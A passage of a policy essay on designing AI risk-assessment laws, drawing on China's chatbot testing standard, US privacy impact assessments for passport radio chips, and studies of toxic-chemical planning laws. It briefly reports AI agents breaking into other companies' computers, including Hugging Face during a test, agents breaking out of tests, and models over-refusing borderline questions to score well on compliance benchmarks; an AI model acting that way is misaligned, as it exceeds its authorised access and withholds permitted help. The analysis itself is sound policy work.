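|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90 per cent |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95 per cent |
| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5 per cent |

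This avoids several faults of the Western documents. The company knows the limit before it tests, and a bad enough result counts as a failure whatever the company writes about it. The two refusal tests also work well together, because a model that refused everything would fail the last one. The samples are large enough to catch most models that clearly fall short of the standard. For example, a model that answers 7 per cent of the forbidden questions has about a one in ten chance of passing on a sample of 300.

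The results are less comparable than they look, though, because each company builds its own question bank. A company that scores 93 per cent may have written easier questions than one that scores 91. The regulator also keeps its discretion despite the numerical template, and can ask for more than the written minimum. In 2024 it was requiring companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*. Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?* describes officials visiting companies including ByteDance and Alibaba that year to review their models' training data.

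Averaging can also hide a complete failure on one risk. The standard requires at least 50 questions on the promotion of terrorism or extremism. In a bank of 2,000, a model that gave an unacceptable answer to all 50 would lower its average score by only 2.5 percentage points, and could still pass comfortably. For some other risks, such as endangering a person's health, the minimum is 20 questions, so failing all of them would lower the average by only 1 point. A separate pass mark for each risk would fix this, but the company would need more questions on the less-tested risks to get a reliable result.

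Companies can also prepare for a test they know is coming. Woo, in *China's AI regulations, which require chatbots to pass a 2,000-question ideological test*, reports that specialised agencies now help them pass. This preparation can make a model safer if it learns to refuse dangerous requests, but the model may learn only to refuse anything that resembles the test. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) put 2,303 questions to several models and found that their high compliance scores depended on refusing ambiguous or borderline questions. Under China's standard, a model should refuse only clearly extreme or harmful requests and answer everything else. The standard's tests may miss this over-refusal if companies fill both question banks, the one a model should refuse and the one it should answer, with obvious cases.

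The most serious limitation is that all 31 listed risks concern the content of training data or answers, such as subversion, discrimination, breach of copyright and inaccurate medical information. None involves help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons, or a model escaping its developer's control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that China's rules cover AI output more completely than any other country's but cover agents "not at all". A company could pass every question and learn nothing about whether its agents might break into another company's computers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, because that harm came from the agents' actions rather than their answers.

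Even in this standard, the tests become a formality where the drafters had no number to use. To assess a model's accuracy, the reviewer only has to check that the company has technical measures to improve it, and doesn't have to count how often the answers are wrong. Companies that the standard regulates, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, helped draft it. They know the technology well but have an interest in tests they can pass.

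A law could combine a small set of fixed tests with an open-ended section on what those tests miss. The regulator would get some comparable numbers, and developers would still have to think about their own models. The regulator should probably write the fixed questions and keep them secret until the test, as exam boards do. It would need staff to replace them regularly, and it couldn't publish the best questions for outsiders to criticise.

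### Before or after the decision

American law requires a department to carry out a privacy assessment before it develops or buys a system. The State Department finished its assessment several months before it ordered tests of the passport chip's vulnerability in February 2005, so the assessment couldn't take the results into account.

The delay limited what the critics could achieve. They helped get protections added to the chip, and the launch slipped by a year. But the department never properly considered whether to use a radio chip at all, given what the protections would cost. Bamberger and Mulligan think this is typical, because late comments tend to change details and leave the basic design alone.

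An AI developer's options also shrink over time. Suppose that removing certain biology papers from the training data would cost $1 million before training, but retraining the finished model without them would cost $50 million. If the developer values the reduction in risk at $10 million, an assessment before training would lead it to remove the papers. If the assessment came at release, retraining would cost too much, and the developer would have to rely on safeguards added afterwards.

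California's transparency reports and the EU's Model Reports are generally due by launch, so the analysis can influence the release if the developer finishes it early enough. They come too late to influence training or testing, which can also do harm, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. California's summaries of risk from internal use, normally quarterly, come closer to covering these earlier stages, but a developer may have used a new model for weeks before the state hears about it.

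China's standard includes one useful early check. Before a company collects training data from a source, it must examine a random sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or harmful. It then repeats the check on the collected data. China has its own definition of harmful content, but a developer elsewhere could use the same method to look for other material, such as detailed instructions for making pathogens.

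The main argument against early assessment is that the author knows much less at that stage. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, and developers can't reliably predict what a larger model will be able to do. If the law required a full report before training, developers would have to fill it with guesses or with material from the last model. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that supervision after the event no longer manages risk effectively when AI systems act by themselves, which is a reason to start earlier. But they also describe how an agent's behaviour can drift as it interacts with other systems, so an early assessment won't stay accurate.

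A sensible compromise would be to write the document in stages. Before training, the developer could state in a few pages what it expects the model to be able to do, which data it has excluded and what result would make it stop. It could test the model before giving staff or automated agents wide access, and then complete the report before release. At each stage, the developer would also check the predictions it made in the previous one.

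Early documents may be harder for the public to see. In 2006 a federal court refused an advocacy group's request for draft privacy assessments because they were "predecisional", meaning written before officials had made a decision. One argument for this rule is that officials may write more frankly in private, but it also hides their analysis during the only period when criticism could easily change the plan. An AI law could require developers to publish these early documents once the model is released. That would be too late for critics to influence that model, but they could see whether the developer had considered a danger in time.

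### One law and two departments

In 2002 Congress required federal departments to assess the privacy risks of new computer systems that hold personal information. Under the official guidance, departments were to identify the threats, discuss alternatives and safeguards, explain the final design and say what the assessment had changed. Bamberger and Mulligan compared how two departments did this for programmes that used radio chips.

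The State Department's assessment of the new passport was seven paragraphs long, about a page and a half, and didn't mention the radio chip, let alone its risks or the alternatives to it. The Department of Homeland Security wrote two assessments of US-VISIT, a programme to record foreign visitors entering and leaving the country, which later planned to put chips in the forms that some visitors carried. Together they ran to more than 40 pages and described how the system worked and where the data went, with charts of the threats to privacy and the safeguard for each. They also contained what the guidance asked for, most of which was missing from the State Department's assessment.

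Other assessments show a similar difference. CDT (2008), an advocacy group for civil liberties online, told a Senate committee that most of the State Department's assessments were one or two pages long, while those of some other departments, such as Homeland Security, were 25 to 35 pages.

External pressure doesn't easily explain this, because both departments faced little of it. The White House budget office was supposed to oversee the assessments but had left privacy to a policy analyst with limited authority. Congress showed little interest, and nobody had challenged an assessment in court. Bamberger and Mulligan therefore looked inside the departments and found three differences.

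Nuala O'Connor Kelly, the chief privacy officer at Homeland Security, reported directly to the head of the department and had his support. She prevented the department and the White House from editing her office's assessments. Assessments from the rest of the department also needed her office's approval, and GAO's *DHS Privacy Office Has Made Progress but Faces Continuing Challenges* (2007) lists this review among the office's main responsibilities. At the State Department, the official in charge of privacy was an assistant secretary with many other duties, and the post was vacant for more than a year after he left in 2005.

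Kelly also hired people with varied expertise, including lawyers and technologists who had worked on privacy before. She placed privacy officers inside the department's operating units, and US-VISIT had its own. These officers could learn how a system worked while its designers were still making choices.

The remaining difference was an advisory committee of outside experts, which set its own agenda and questioned officials about their projects. Bamberger and Mulligan cite psychological research suggesting that people try harder to anticipate objections when they must explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. This effect may well have helped later work. But the department announced the committee's first members in February 2005, after it had published both US-VISIT assessments, so the committee can't explain much of the depth of those assessments.

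Two departments are a small sample, and Kelly was one of the people Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed. US-VISIT was also a larger system than the passport chip and needed more description. Homeland Security was not consistently good either. In the government's figures for 2006, it had no complete, current assessment for 76 per cent of the systems that needed one. The State Department claimed to have assessed 151 per cent of its systems, apparently because it counted them differently, and a regulator that only counted filings would have rated it above Homeland Security.

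A good author may still have to rely on someone else's poor assessment. When US-VISIT later assessed the equipment that would read the new passports, it left the passports' own risks to the countries that issued them, which for American passports meant the State Department. The same could happen in AI if a company builds a product on someone else's model and relies on the developer's thin report. Reed and colleagues note that knowledge of a risk often stays with one company in the supply chain, sometimes for commercial reasons.

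Thorough analysis didn't always persuade Homeland Security either. Route Fifty's *State to DHS* (2006) reported that in May 2006 department officials were still determined to put long-range chips in a new border card, although a committee in their own department had just condemned using such chips to identify people. State Department officials, who had learned from the trouble over passports, were trying to dissuade them. The following year Homeland Security did abandon the chips in visitors' forms. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the privacy assessments greatly helped to bring this about, but government auditors had also found that the chips couldn't show whether the person leaving was the one who had entered, which would have been reason enough to abandon them.

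Kelly's arrangements didn't last. After she resigned, the post was empty for ten months, and her successor had less experience in privacy policy. A new head of the department also moved some authority over privacy to a central policy office. To get the same depth, an AI law would have to protect the author's position, for example by requiring developers to tell the regulator when they remove or overrule the author.

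Hiring an outside author isn't a simple solution, since a contractor wrote much of the Nimrod safety case. An outsider may know too little about the system, while someone who helped build it may be too attached to it. Homeland Security placed specialists close to the work but had them answer to someone senior outside it. Bamberger and Mulligan acknowledge that closeness and independence conflict, because people who work closely with a team may become less willing to criticise it. An AI developer could similarly put risk analysts in each model team and have them report to a board member who can stop a launch.

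### Compulsory planning and toxic releases

The privacy comparison shows that authorship can change a document, but a law about risk has to change what companies do. The economist Lori Bennear tested whether one group of laws did this in factories. In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that made manufacturers review how they used toxic chemicals and plan how to use or release less. This approach is called management-based regulation. It requires a company to analyse its own operations and set its own goals and procedures, but doesn't prescribe the method or the result. California's requirement that AI developers write their own safety frameworks takes much the same approach.

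Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 plants across the country. She compared changes at plants covered by the planning laws with changes at plants that weren't, which matters because toxic releases might have fallen everywhere. If similar plants cut their releases from 100 tonnes to 80 without a planning law and from 100 to 60 with one, the law's estimated effect would be a cut of 20 tonnes, not 40.

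Releases fell further at plants subject to planning laws, by roughly 30 per cent on her estimate. The effect lasted about six years after a state adopted its law. These plants were also more likely to reduce pollution at its source, for instance by replacing a toxic solvent, instead of only treating the waste. That makes the result more convincing, because the laws required companies to look for such changes.

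The states chose whether to adopt these laws, so those that did may have been stricter with polluters in other ways. The data also came from the companies' own reports to a federal register. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower the releases that plants report, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. Some of the measured improvement could therefore be a change in reporting. Bennear checked for one such change, whether plants began to report fewer chemicals.

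The limited duration has at least two plausible explanations. Companies may have found the cheap improvements in their first few plans and then treated later plans as paperwork. Or plants in other states may have caught up by copying the same methods. An AI developer's early assessments may also find the easiest improvements, though each new model should give the developer something new to look for.

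Bennear's result is the best evidence here that compulsory planning can change conduct even when the law leaves the goals to the company. But a factory can weigh the solvent it buys and the waste it throws away, so a manager who writes a plan can see within a year whether it worked. Using less may also save the factory money. AI developers can measure some things as directly, such as how many accounts they catch misusing a model or how often an agent breaks out of a test, and for those risks the comparison with factories is reasonable. But they have no yearly count of catastrophes to reduce, and a safeguard against a catastrophe may cost them money without any visible return.
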